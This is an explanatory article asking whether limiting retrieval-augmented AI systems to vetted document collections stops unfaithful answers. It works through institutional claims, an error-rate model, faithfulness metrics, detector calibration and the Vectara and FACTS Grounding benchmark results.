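# Does restricting AI retrieval to vetted sources prevent unfaithful answers and summaries?

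## The claim, and the two places where a sourced answer can go wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a way of building AI systems that look things up before they answer. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write fluent answers from its training alone, but those answers come without a source and reflect only what was in the training data. A RAG system first fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model then writes an answer from them. Some systems fetch from the open web, while others fetch only from a vetted collection, a closed set of documents that an institution has reviewed or chosen, such as a newspaper's archive, a database of court decisions or a health agency's website. Builders of these closed systems often promise reliable answers because the documents are reliable, but the model can still misrepresent what a reliable document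 says.

### From collection to answer

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a working example, the British government's chatbot. GOV.UK Chat draws only on the hundreds of thousands of pages of guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. Before the chatbot takes questions, engineers filter these pages to favour authoritative and current ones, remove any that contain personal information, and split the rest into sections that keep their headings.

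The software searches for sections close in meaning to the question, even if the wording differs, then reorders the results to put more current and relevant types of document first. It places the best passages in the prompt, the text that the model receives, with an instruction to base the answer only on GOV.UK guidance. The model then writes the answer and cites the pages it used, and a separate check screens the answer.

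Vetting determines which documents the search can reach. The search can still return a good page about the wrong benefit, and the model still composes the answer word by word, drawing on both the retrieved passages and what it learned in training. An instruction to use only the passages is just more text in the prompt, and does not stop it drawing on its training. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, trace the difficulty to how models learn. Standard training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether that word comes from a supplied document or from memory, so nothing in it favours the document when the two disagree.

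### What institutions promise

The strong form of the claim is that a system that can read only vetted documents will not make things up. The weak form is that vetting makes errors less frequent.

The strong form of the claim is usually a promise about "hallucination", the common word for output that a model makes up. In September 2025, the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer launched UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot that answers clinicians only from the company's own expert-written reference work (Wolters Kluwer, 2025). Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reports the company's claim that closing the tool off from the wider web eliminates the chance of hallucination. The company's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, is more guarded in the same article, saying researchers have found that hallucinations persist even in systems based on medical content.

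The legal publisher LexisNexis promises less than it first seems to, because its claim covers only linked citations. Wellen, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, offers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from a "closed universe" of company content, but concedes that no such tool can deliver 100% accuracy. Another version of the post, Wellen (2024), *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, instead calls the citations "verified and reliable" and explains that the system checks that the cited cases are real. That check doesn't establish that a case supports the sentence citing it.

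In news, the argument for restricting retrieval is mostly about bad sources. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, opened a chatbot in June 2026 that answers only from 12,000 publishers its journalists judged reliable. Its audits had found that leading AI models spread false claims on controversial topics 35% of the time, which it blames partly on disinformation networks that plant false claims online. Restricting sources is a sensible response to that problem. The company also describes guardrails "to prevent hallucinating", but its reasoning here is weaker, because the guardrail is a catalogue of 64,000 false claims already in circulation and would not include one the model had just invented.

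The weak form is easier to defend. LexisNexis elsewhere lists its authoritative content among the ways its tool "reduces" the risk of hallucination. The review *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that grounding answers in retrieved text significantly lowers hallucination rates in question answering, as long as the search can find a correct reference. However, that finding compares retrieval with no retrieval, so it doesn't show whether a vetted collection does better than the open web.

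Institutions have good reasons to want the claim to be true. Bonis's main worry is that a clinician may act on a wrong answer without noticing the mistake. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a World Bank research assistant built on more than 4,000 of the bank's own reports, for policy staff who must be able to trace every statement to a page. Public bodies also have their reputations to protect. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) studied an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. They point out that people who consult such a service on a contested matter rely on the institution to stand behind both the facts and the sources. In March 2026, a British minister listed exclusive use of GOV.UK guidance among GOV.UK Chat's safeguards for reliability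 and security, in a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page.

Users can come to believe the strong form of the claim unprompted. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes tests in which some people believed that the chatbot's answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. The designers responded with warnings that any product built on current models can hallucinate.

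### Faithful and factual

An answer is *faithful* if the documents that the model received support it, whether or not those documents are true. It is *factual* if it is true of the world, whatever the documents contain. Suppose that a vaccine requires two doses, and that a clinic's chatbot answers patients from the clinic's leaflet. All four combinations can occur:

| Leaflet | Chatbot's answer | Faithful? | Factual? |
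|---|---|---|---|
| Two doses | Two doses | Yes | Yes |
| One dose (out of date) | One dose | Yes | No |
| One dose (out of date) | Two doses | No | Yes |
| Two doses | Three doses | No | No |

The answer "one dose" is a *source error*, meaning that it accurately repeats a false, outdated or unsuitable document. The clinic can fix it by correcting the leaflet. The answer "three doses" is a *synthesis error*, a claim that the model introduced while writing and that the documents do not support. Reviewing the leaflet again would not fix this error, because the leaflet was already correct.

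Synthesis errors can contradict the sources or go beyond them. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction. An answer of "three doses" contradicts the leaflet. An answer that gives the right number but adds that the second dose must follow within ten days goes beyond the leaflet, which mentions no interval. Additions are hard to judge because they may well be true. In one example from *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026), the model wrote that people make sesame milk by grinding the seeds to a powder and mixing them with water, and credited this to one of its passages. The dataset labels the statement a hallucination, with the note that it "might be correct" but that the passages do not directly give the method.

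*Fabrication* is the synthesis error in which the model invents something, such as a quotation from the clinic's head nurse or a trial that nobody ran. It is the most embarrassing kind of synthesis error for an institution and the kind that the strong claim rules out, but a misread number or a dropped "unless" can harm a patient just as much.

*Coverage* is the share of users' questions that the collection has the material to answer. The Icelandic service's archive dates from 2011 to 2013, so it has little on the political debate of 2026. *Abstention* is declining to answer because the retrieved documents do not contain the answer. An abstention avoids an error but leaves the question unanswered, which a count of errors alone does not show. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question gets a perfect faithfulness score.

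### A simple model of the error rate

Some arithmetic shows how much vetting could achieve. Let *s* be the share of retrieved claims that are false, and *u* the share of written claims that are both unfaithful and wrong. A written claim can be wrong because the model got it wrong while writing, which happens with probability *u*. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *u*, the model passes on what it retrieved, and the claim is wrong if the source was. If the two kinds of error are independent, the total is

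error rate = *u* + (1 − *u*)*s* = *s* + *u* − *su*.

Take *u* to be 6%, and suppose that 10% of the claims retrieved from the open web are false. The error rate is then 10% + 6% − 0.6%, or 15.4%. Now let a vetted collection cut the false claims to 1%. The error rate falls to 6.9%, less than half of what it was, and the weak claim comes out well. The strong claim does not. Even a collection without a single false sentence leaves the error rate at 6%, and no amount of vetting takes it lower. (These figures are only illustrative.)

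Vetting also raises the share of errors made in writing the answer, from about 39% in the open-web case to about 86%. An institution that has already cleaned up its documents therefore gains little from cleaning them further.

These rates are per claim, but people read whole answers. If each answer makes ten claims and errors occur independently, a 6.9% error rate per claim means that about half the answers contain at least one error. A study that counts faulty answers will therefore report a much higher rate than one that counts faulty claims, even for the same system.

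The formula slightly overstates the total because it leaves out unfaithful claims that happen to be true, as when the chatbot contradicts an outdated leaflet but gives the right dose. It also leaves out omissions. When assessors mark a GOV.UK Chat answer as inaccurate, it is often because the answer covered only part of the question, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026).

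The most important assumption in the worked example is that *u* is independent of the collection. The example held *u* at 6% when the collection changed, as though the model would write equally well from any set of documents. There are reasons to doubt this, some suggesting that a change of collection would raise *u* and others that it would lower it.

A closed collection covers fewer questions than the web, so a search will more often return passages that are on topic but lack the answer. The model may then supply the answer from memory, which raises *u*, or it may abstain. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that the models it tested often answered wrongly in this situation instead of declining, and that models abstained less when given retrieved text. The newer system in Iceland mostly declined when its archive lacked the answer. Whether a vetted system answers or abstains probably depends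 as much on the model and its instructions as on the documents.

Vetting could also raise *u* if the vetted documents conflict with what the model learned in training. Models often fall back on their training when the retrieved text disagrees with it, as Ju and colleagues note, and a specialist or old collection may disagree with it more often than ordinary web pages do. But good documents may also be easier to follow. A model has less to confuse in a single clearly written page with its headings intact than in several web pages that contradict one another, so vetting could instead lower *u* as well as *s*.

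Even the weak claim could depend on the size of this effect. In the example, vetting stops helping once the gaps and conflicts raise *u* from 6% to about 14.5%, because the added errors in writing then cancel the gain from better sources. If cleaner documents lower *u* instead, vetting helps more than the formula suggests, though the strong claim would still require *u* to reach zero. Which of these happens can't be determined by arithmetic alone; it requires experiments that hold the model fixed and change the collection, and measurements of *u* when every document is sound.

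### One word for both kinds of error

Such measurements are harder to interpret because researchers use "hallucination" for both source errors and synthesis errors. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first "factuality" hallucinations and the second "faithfulness" hallucinations. The Government Digital Service defines hallucination as incorrect information that the system presents as fact. By that definition, a chatbot that faithfully repeats an outdated leaflet is hallucinating, but under a strict faithfulness definition it is not.

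Some definitions differ even more. *HalluScore* (2026) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for an answer that misinterprets the question, which is unrelated to retrieved documents. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes reserving "hallucination" for confident errors, so a wrong answer with an honest hedge would no longer count.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formally define two of the competing rules. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement, such as a date or a name, that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the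 first rule but passes the second. Both rules treat the reference as correct, which makes sense when it is an answer key, but both would mark down the chatbot that gave the right dose when the leaflet was outdated. Valjakka and colleagues warn that findings from different benchmarks may not be directly comparable because the rules differ, so a "hallucination rate" means little without knowing which rule produced it.

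## How unfaithfulness is measured

Measuring *u*, the rate of errors made in writing, requires comparing each answer with the documents it is based on. People do this best, but they are slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check each short machine-written biography. Most large studies therefore rely on *factual-consistency metrics*, which automatically score how far a source document supports a text. Many of these metrics come from research on summarisation, where a summary may contain only what the article contains. Checking an answer against retrieved passages poses the same problem.

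*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example short enough to work through by hand with each method. The source reads, "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary reads, "The Knicks beat the Bucks." All three are basketball teams, and the summary names the wrong loser.

### Shared words

ROUGE, for many years the standard score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. If the source's first sentence is used as the reference, the flawed summary matches it on four of five words and three of four pairs of neighbouring words, so it scores 0.80 on words and 0.75 on pairs. A correct summary, "The Rockets lost to the Knicks", scores only 0.73 and 0.44 because it words the same fact differently.

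ROUGE ranks the wrong summary higher because it counts every word equally, even when a single word makes the summary wrong. The same happens with a changed date or dose. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but leaves nearly all the matches intact. In their tests on news summaries, ROUGE's word-pair score had a correlation of 0.18 with people's judgments, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

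### Entailment

A better approach is to test whether the summary follows from the source. Natural language inference models do this for pairs of sentences by estimating the probability that one supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. Early attempts to use them on summaries did barely better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to input length, because the models were trained on single sentences but were given whole articles. In one example, a model estimated a 0.91 probability that an article supported a summary, although the summary's last sentence was unsupported.

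SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences and scores how well each source sentence supports each summary sentence. It keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. In the example that the model had gotten wrong, the three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average fell to 0.67, and the 0.04 made the unsupported sentence easy to find.

The basketball summary has one sentence, so there are only two pairs to score. In Fabbri and colleagues' illustration, the sentence about the Rockets gives the summary 0.03 support and the sentence about the fans gives it 0.08. The method keeps 0.08, which is low enough to flag the summary. (It ignores the 0.90 probability that the first sentence contradicts the summary, which is a stronger clue.)

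AlignScore, from 2023, also splits the texts and combines the scores, but it compares summary sentences with longer chunks of the source and was trained on several kinds of text comparison. A two-sentence source fits in one chunk, so AlignScore would make only one comparison here.

### Questions and answers

Wang and colleagues' method, QAGS, generates questions from the summary, answers each question once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the two answers. QAFactEval is a later version with better components. In the example, QAFactEval picks out "the Bucks" and generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" The answer from the source is "the Rockets", and its overlap with "the Bucks" scores 0.20. A second question might be "Who beat the Bucks?" The source doesn't contain an answer, so QAFactEval would score this question 0, and the average over both questions would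 be 0.10.

On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with people's judgments, about three times that of ROUGE's word-pair score. On a second set, whose summaries paraphrase more heavily, the correlation was only 0.17. QAGS may therefore be less reliable for retrieval systems, since chatbots paraphrase a great deal.

### One claim at a time

A single sentence can be partly right. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. FActScore therefore breaks a text into short statements of one fact each and calculates

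score = supported facts ÷ all facts.

The source does not support the basketball summary's only fact, so the summary scores 0. If the summary were "The Knicks beat the Bucks, and the fans were excited", it would score 50%, though the result of the game would still be wrong. SummaC's average can rise in the same way. Adding a second sentence copied from the source, with a support score of 0.99, would raise the average from 0.08 to about 0.54.

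Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, appended accurate sentences from the source to summaries with known errors. Most of the metrics they tested then gave the summaries higher scores, even though the errors remained. The increase was often as large as when a person had corrected the errors. For an institution that cares whether an answer contains any error, it is safer to fail the whole answer if a single claim fails.

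FActScore originally checked biographies against Wikipedia, regardless of what the model had read. To measure faithfulness in a RAG system with it, the evaluator has to replace Wikipedia with the retrieved passages.

Checking every claim with a large model is expensive, so developers built MiniCheck, a small model from 2024 that takes a document and a claim and returns "supported" or "unsupported". They trained it on artificially generated errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it matches GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost. On the basketball claim, it should return "unsupported", or 0.

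### A language model as judge

The simplest method to set up is to give a large language model the source and the answer and ask whether the source supports the answer. A capable model would almost certainly give the basketball summary a failing verdict of 0 and explain that the losing team is wrong.

Ramprasad and Wallace compared one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, with five older metrics. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently scored corrected summaries above flawed ones while keeping its scores steady under harmless rewording. However, its scores also depended on what it had learned in training. The researchers paired Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims with two summaries each, one that matched the altered text and one that was true but unsupported by it. The judge rated the unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate.

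Three per cent is small, but it occurs in cases where checking answers against the vetted sources matters most. If a health agency changes a dose and the chatbot gives the old one from memory, a judge whose training data also contains the old dose may miss the error.

Judges are also worse at grading how wrong an answer is. Gharsallah and colleagues produced four versions of each correct answer with progressively more errors, such as a changed date, then a changed country. Methods that split answers into claims tracked the decline in accuracy better than a judge that scored the answer directly. The experiments compared answers with a reference answer, not with a source document, so this is only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

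### How well the metrics agree with people

The rate of agreement with people is a poor test of a detector because most answers are fine. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) compared language-model judges with physicians on whether medical answers met particular criteria. A fake judge that marked every criterion as met agreed with the physicians 85% of the time but caught none of the failures. GPT-5 agreed only 72% of the time but caught 82% of the failures. These criteria concerned medical quality, not faithfulness to a source, but agreement rates are misleading in the same way for faithfulness detectors when most answers are faithful.

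Researchers therefore usually report *balanced accuracy*, the average of *sensitivity* (the share of real errors that the detector flags) and *specificity* (the share of sound texts that it passes). The fake judge has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than random guessing.

By this measure, older results look better than they should. AggreFact, a benchmark from 2022, pooled earlier collections of summaries that people had labelled, and found that metrics lost accuracy on summaries from newer models. Ramprasad and Wallace give the likely reason, which is that newer models make different kinds of error. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detectors on AggreFact's summaries from models that predate ChatGPT and on three sets from large language models. The figures are balanced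 accuracy in per cent, with each detector judging the whole summary at once:

| Detector | AggreFact (pre-ChatGPT models) | RAGTruth (news) | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench (hard cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large version | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, from the software company Vectara | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
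| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

AlignScore drops to little better than chance on newer summaries, partly because it was given whole summaries to score. It reached 67.9% on RAGTruth when given one claim at a time. The large judges still performed well, except on FaithBench. Every method in the full comparison averaged below 78% across the four datasets.

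*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a deliberately difficult benchmark. It draws on summaries from ten language models and keeps passages where popular detectors disagreed. Human annotators, most of them specialists in the subject, then labelled 660 summaries. When detectors were first tested on these, the best reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. This shows that detectors fail on subtle errors, but it is weak evidence of how often they fail on ordinary text, because the selection left out the easy cases. Selecting passages this way also put the detectors involved, such as HHEM and GPT-4o, at a disadvantage.

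Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge method scores 84% on FaithBench, the best result in their work. It gives the judge model, o3-mini, nine other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by people, before the model assesses a new one. This works well for ranking models on a fixed set of articles, but no such annotations exist for the new questions a chatbot answers every day.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are much more capable, so the figures probably understate how well models can now judge faithfulness. But a stronger model's judgments still need checking against people's. GPT-5 rejected 30% of what Ren's physicians had accepted, and Ren chose a weaker open model whose overall rate was closer to the physicians'.

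Two detectors with similar scores can also disagree about which claims are wrong. LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets of human-labeled claims, many from language models, and its public leaderboard ranks detectors by balanced accuracy. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined the two leaders at the time, a MiniCheck model at 77.4% and GPT-4-turbo at 76.2%. It divided the benchmark into 14 parts. On five of them, fewer than half of the claims that either detector flagged were flagged by both.

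This disagreement affects the error rates that studies report. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the error rate for claims by 12 points and a smaller MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11, though the two had the same balanced accuracy. For whole summaries, the gaps grew to 18 and 21 points. Godbole and Jia also found that detectors often passed unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document and rejected supported claims that paraphrased it. Even specialised detectors therefore seem to share some of ROUGE's weakness of rewarding word overlap.

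A yes-or-no label also doesn't show whether the detector found the actual mistake. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) introduces FINAL, a benchmark that requires the detector to locate each error. According to the paper, nearly all earlier tests of detectors used a single label for the whole text.

The human labels are uncertain too. Statistics for agreement between labellers run from 0, no better than chance, to 1, perfect agreement. The paid online workers who labelled Wang and colleagues' summaries reached 0.51 on one set and 0.34 on the other. Agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.80 on the four SummaC datasets that report it. Agreement among FaithBench's specialists was sometimes as low as 0 when they first worked alone, and improved greatly after they discussed their differences.

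Much of this disagreement comes from borderline cases. Bao and colleagues added the label "benign" for unsupported statements that are true and that a reader would accept, and "questionable" for statements on which reasonable people differ. Agreement was 0.75 on summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly bad, but 0.58 when the borderline labels were included. Error rates also depend on which labels count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on these hard cases was 49% counting only clear, unwanted errors and 84% counting the borderline labels too. Short factual claims are easier to judge, and Min and colleagues' annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of them.

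### How a detector distorts a low error rate

Even a good detector can give a misleading rate when real errors are rare. Suppose a system makes errors in 3% of its answers, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 answers, 30 contain an error, and the detector flags 27 of them. It also flags 5% of the 970 error-free answers, or 48.5 on average. That makes 75.5 flagged answers, so the measured error rate is about 7.6%, two and a half times the true rate. Only 36% of the flagged answers contain a real error.

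In general, if *t* is the true error rate, *a* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity), then

measured rate = *at* + *f*(1 − *t*).

With this detector, a system that never made an error would still have a measured error rate of 5%, so a small measured rate does not by itself refute the strong claim that vetted collections bring the true rate to zero. The detector also understates improvement. If an institution halved its true error rate from 6% to 3%, the measured rate would fall only from 10.1% to 7.6%.

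FaithJudge would do worse on this test. Tamber and colleagues' counts imply a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87% on FaithBench. At those levels, a true unfaithfulness rate of 3% would show up as about 15%. Ordinary answers should cause fewer false alarms than FaithBench's hard cases, but the effect is large enough that no one should take a measured rate of a few per cent at face value.

Missed errors lower the measured rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge screening a commercial system's conversations with customers caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a detector caught a fifth of all errors and raised no false alarms, a true rate of 3% would appear as 0.6%. For the detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, false alarms outnumber misses whenever the true rate is below one third.

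If the detector's own error rates are known, the formula can be turned round:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*a* − *f*).

In the example, this gives (0.0755 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 3%. Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges and adds confidence intervals. The evaluator has people label a sample of answers, estimates *a* and *f* from that sample, and applies the formula to the rest.

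At low error rates the correction is very sensitive to *f*. If the specificity were 93%, the same measured rate of 7.55% would imply a true rate of 0.7%, and if it were 97%, a true rate of 5.2%. A sample of 200 sound answers leaves the specificity uncertain by about three points either way, which is too much to distinguish a very reliable system from a mediocre one. The estimate falls below zero when the measured rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction with a detector whose false-alarm rate was 3.2%, and set negative estimates to zero.

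Godbole and Jia tried the correction on four datasets, estimating the detector's error rates from one system's answers and applying them to other systems. The correction made the estimates worse on three of the four. The estimates improved on all four when they instead adjusted the score at which the detector flags a claim, so that its total matched the human count on the sample. They advise against calibrating on the most accurate system because it makes too few errors to estimate the detector's sensitivity.

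Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also shows that a judge can be much better at assessing one model's answers than another's. In a test on biology questions, applying one model's calibration to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The same could happen when comparing a vetted collection with the open web. A detector may raise fewer false alarms on answers drawn from tidy guidance pages than on those from long, messy web pages, which would make the vetted system look more faithful than it is. A fair comparison needs human labels for answers from both systems.

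### What a perfect score leaves out

Most of these metrics check whether the source supports what the summary says, so they do not detect omissions. The summary "The fans were excited" would pass every faithfulness check described here, although it leaves out who won. Min and colleagues say FActScore measures precision, not recall, and warn that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts. The assessors of GOV.UK Chat mark incomplete answers as inaccurate, so they would fail some answers that pass these checks.

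Some metrics do measure omissions. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and tests whether the summary answers them. Fabbri and colleagues chose not to do this in QAFactEval because it mixes up whether a summary is consistent with its source with whether it covers what matters. An institution needs a separate score for each.

Misleading emphasis is harder to detect. FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong publication date. A summary of a drug trial could spend three sentences on a minor benefit and half a sentence on the deaths, and still get a perfect score if each statement appeared in the trial report.

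Faithfulness metrics also do not check whether the source is true or current, so the clinic chatbot that repeats its outdated leaflet gets a perfect score. If the collection contains both the old leaflet and the new one, the answer "one dose" would still score highly because the old leaflet supports it. The contradiction in the new leaflet would not lower the score, because FActScore assumes that the documents do not conflict and SummaC keeps only the strongest support it finds.

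## Benchmarks that hand the model a trusted document

Researchers were studying synthesis errors in news summaries years before chatbots made the problem well known. Maynez and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by its journalist. They concluded that summarisation models often added content the article did not support, and that longer summaries would have the same problem because they are harder to write. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites an analysis that found hallucinated content in 25% of summaries from three systems of that period. Large language models then made fewer such errors. In a document on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding "closed-domain" hallucination, which OpenAI defined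 as making up extra information after an instruction to use only the supplied text. By late 2025, so many models scored near the top of the best-known public test, run by Vectara, that the company replaced it with a harder one.

These tests are useful for judging vetted collections because they isolate the errors a model makes when writing its answer. The tester supplies a document, tells the model to use nothing else, and scores the answer as though the document were correct, so neither a bad source nor a failed search can add errors. In the simple model of the error rate, *s* is zero, so any remaining errors belong to *u*, and better vetting would not remove them. Vectara's *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* argues similarly that, because the model in a RAG system essentially summarises search results, its accuracy as a summariser indicates how accurate the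 system would be if those results were accurate.

Benchmark error rates don't match *u* exactly, because the tests count every unsupported claim as an error, while *u* covers only those that are also wrong. The test documents may also be harder or easier than an institution's own. Benchmarks can therefore show that good documents don't guarantee faithful answers, but a health agency can't learn from them how often its own chatbot will misreport a leaflet.

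### Vectara's harder articles

Vectara's new leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. The longest are 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 24,000 English words. The articles cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex. They range from simpler texts, such as a first-person account of panic attacks, to complex ones, such as a technical manual that explains how the voltages on a chip's pins determine the order in which a device tries to start up.

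Vectara prompts the model to summarise the passage in at most a fifth of its length, without inferring anything or using its own knowledge. The model may decline if the text is unreadable or insufficient. Vectara's detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the hardest articles. To guard against this, Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95%.

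At launch, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, inexpensive models. Google's far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara calls these "thinking" models. They are more often called reasoning models, and they work through a problem in writing before they answer. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally rose with article length.

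Reasoning may make models less faithful, since a model that reasons at length may connect facts that the article leaves separate, and the prompt forbids inference. But the detector could also produce the same pattern. If HHEM rejects supported paraphrases, as the detectors that Godbole and Jia tested often did, a model that rewrites heavily will score worse than one that copies, even if both are faithful. Long and complex articles may also be harder for the detector to check, not just for the model to summarise.

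The open version of HHEM did worse than the large judges in Tamber and colleagues' tests, though the leaderboard uses a commercial version, which may be better. Vectara also sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, so it has some commercial interest in high rates. The ranking probably shows large differences between models better than it shows any model's true error rate, though the ranking also differs on the other major benchmark.

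### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) created FACTS Grounding to test longer answers to more varied requests. It has 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. About 32% of the requests are to find facts, and another 30% are to find and summarise something. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which uses the same prompts but different judges.

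Outside contractors wrote the requests, on subjects that include medicine, law and finance. One request contains a French hospital's study of pregnancy in women over 40 and a question about the outcomes across three kinds of complication. Another is about what a US appeals court concluded on prosecutions for medical marijuana. Someone might put similar questions to a medical or legal tool with a closed collection of documents.

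To score a response, two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, separately judge whether the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole response. The judges also check whether the response adequately addresses the request, because otherwise a model could score well by saying almost nothing. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies only that the company "faced challenges" that affected its revenue. The document supports this answer, but it fails because it doesn't adequately address the question.

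The table gives December 2025 scores, in per cent, for some of the models. The last column comes from a separate test in the same suite, in which models answer factual questions from memory.

| Model | Grounded in the supplied document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
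| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Knowing more facts evidently doesn't make a model better at sticking to a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash got fewer than a third of the memory questions right but came second on grounding, while o3 did much better from memory but came last of these nine models on grounding. Reasoning models don't consistently do well on grounding either, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 near the top and o3 at the bottom.

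Newer models are not always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. GPT-5.2 then scored higher than GPT-5 and was in the lead with 76.17%, according to a March 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko. Institutions that switch to a newer model should therefore test it on their own documents, even if it is better at most other things.

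Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on the same suite's web search test, compared with 69.0% when given a document. This doesn't show that the open web is safer, because the search questions have short answers that are right or wrong, whereas a long response in the grounding test fails if a single claim lacks support. If a typical response contained 20 claims and errors were independent, an error rate of about 1.4% per claim would cause a quarter of the responses to fail.

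### How much of the remaining quarter is real

Taken at face value, the top score means that even the best model fails about one response in four when it has the right document in front of it. Much of this could be the judges' fault. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, and the accuracy figures they report imply that people accepted 252 of the responses and rejected 68. The judges' performance works out as follows:

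| Judge | Bad responses caught, of 68 | Good responses wrongly failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 (49%) | 42 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 (68%) | 69 (27%) |

On average, the judges fail 22% of the responses that people consider fully grounded. A model that never made an unsupported claim would therefore score about 78%, and GPT-5.2 is within two points of that. The correction for imperfect detectors, which subtracts the expected false alarms, reduces GPT-5.2's failure rate from 24% to about 5%. But the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the judges' false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 17%, the corrected failure rate would also be about 17%, and if it were 24%, the corrected failure rate would fall below zero. Some of the failures are also for inadequate answers, which this calculation can't separate from unsupported claims.

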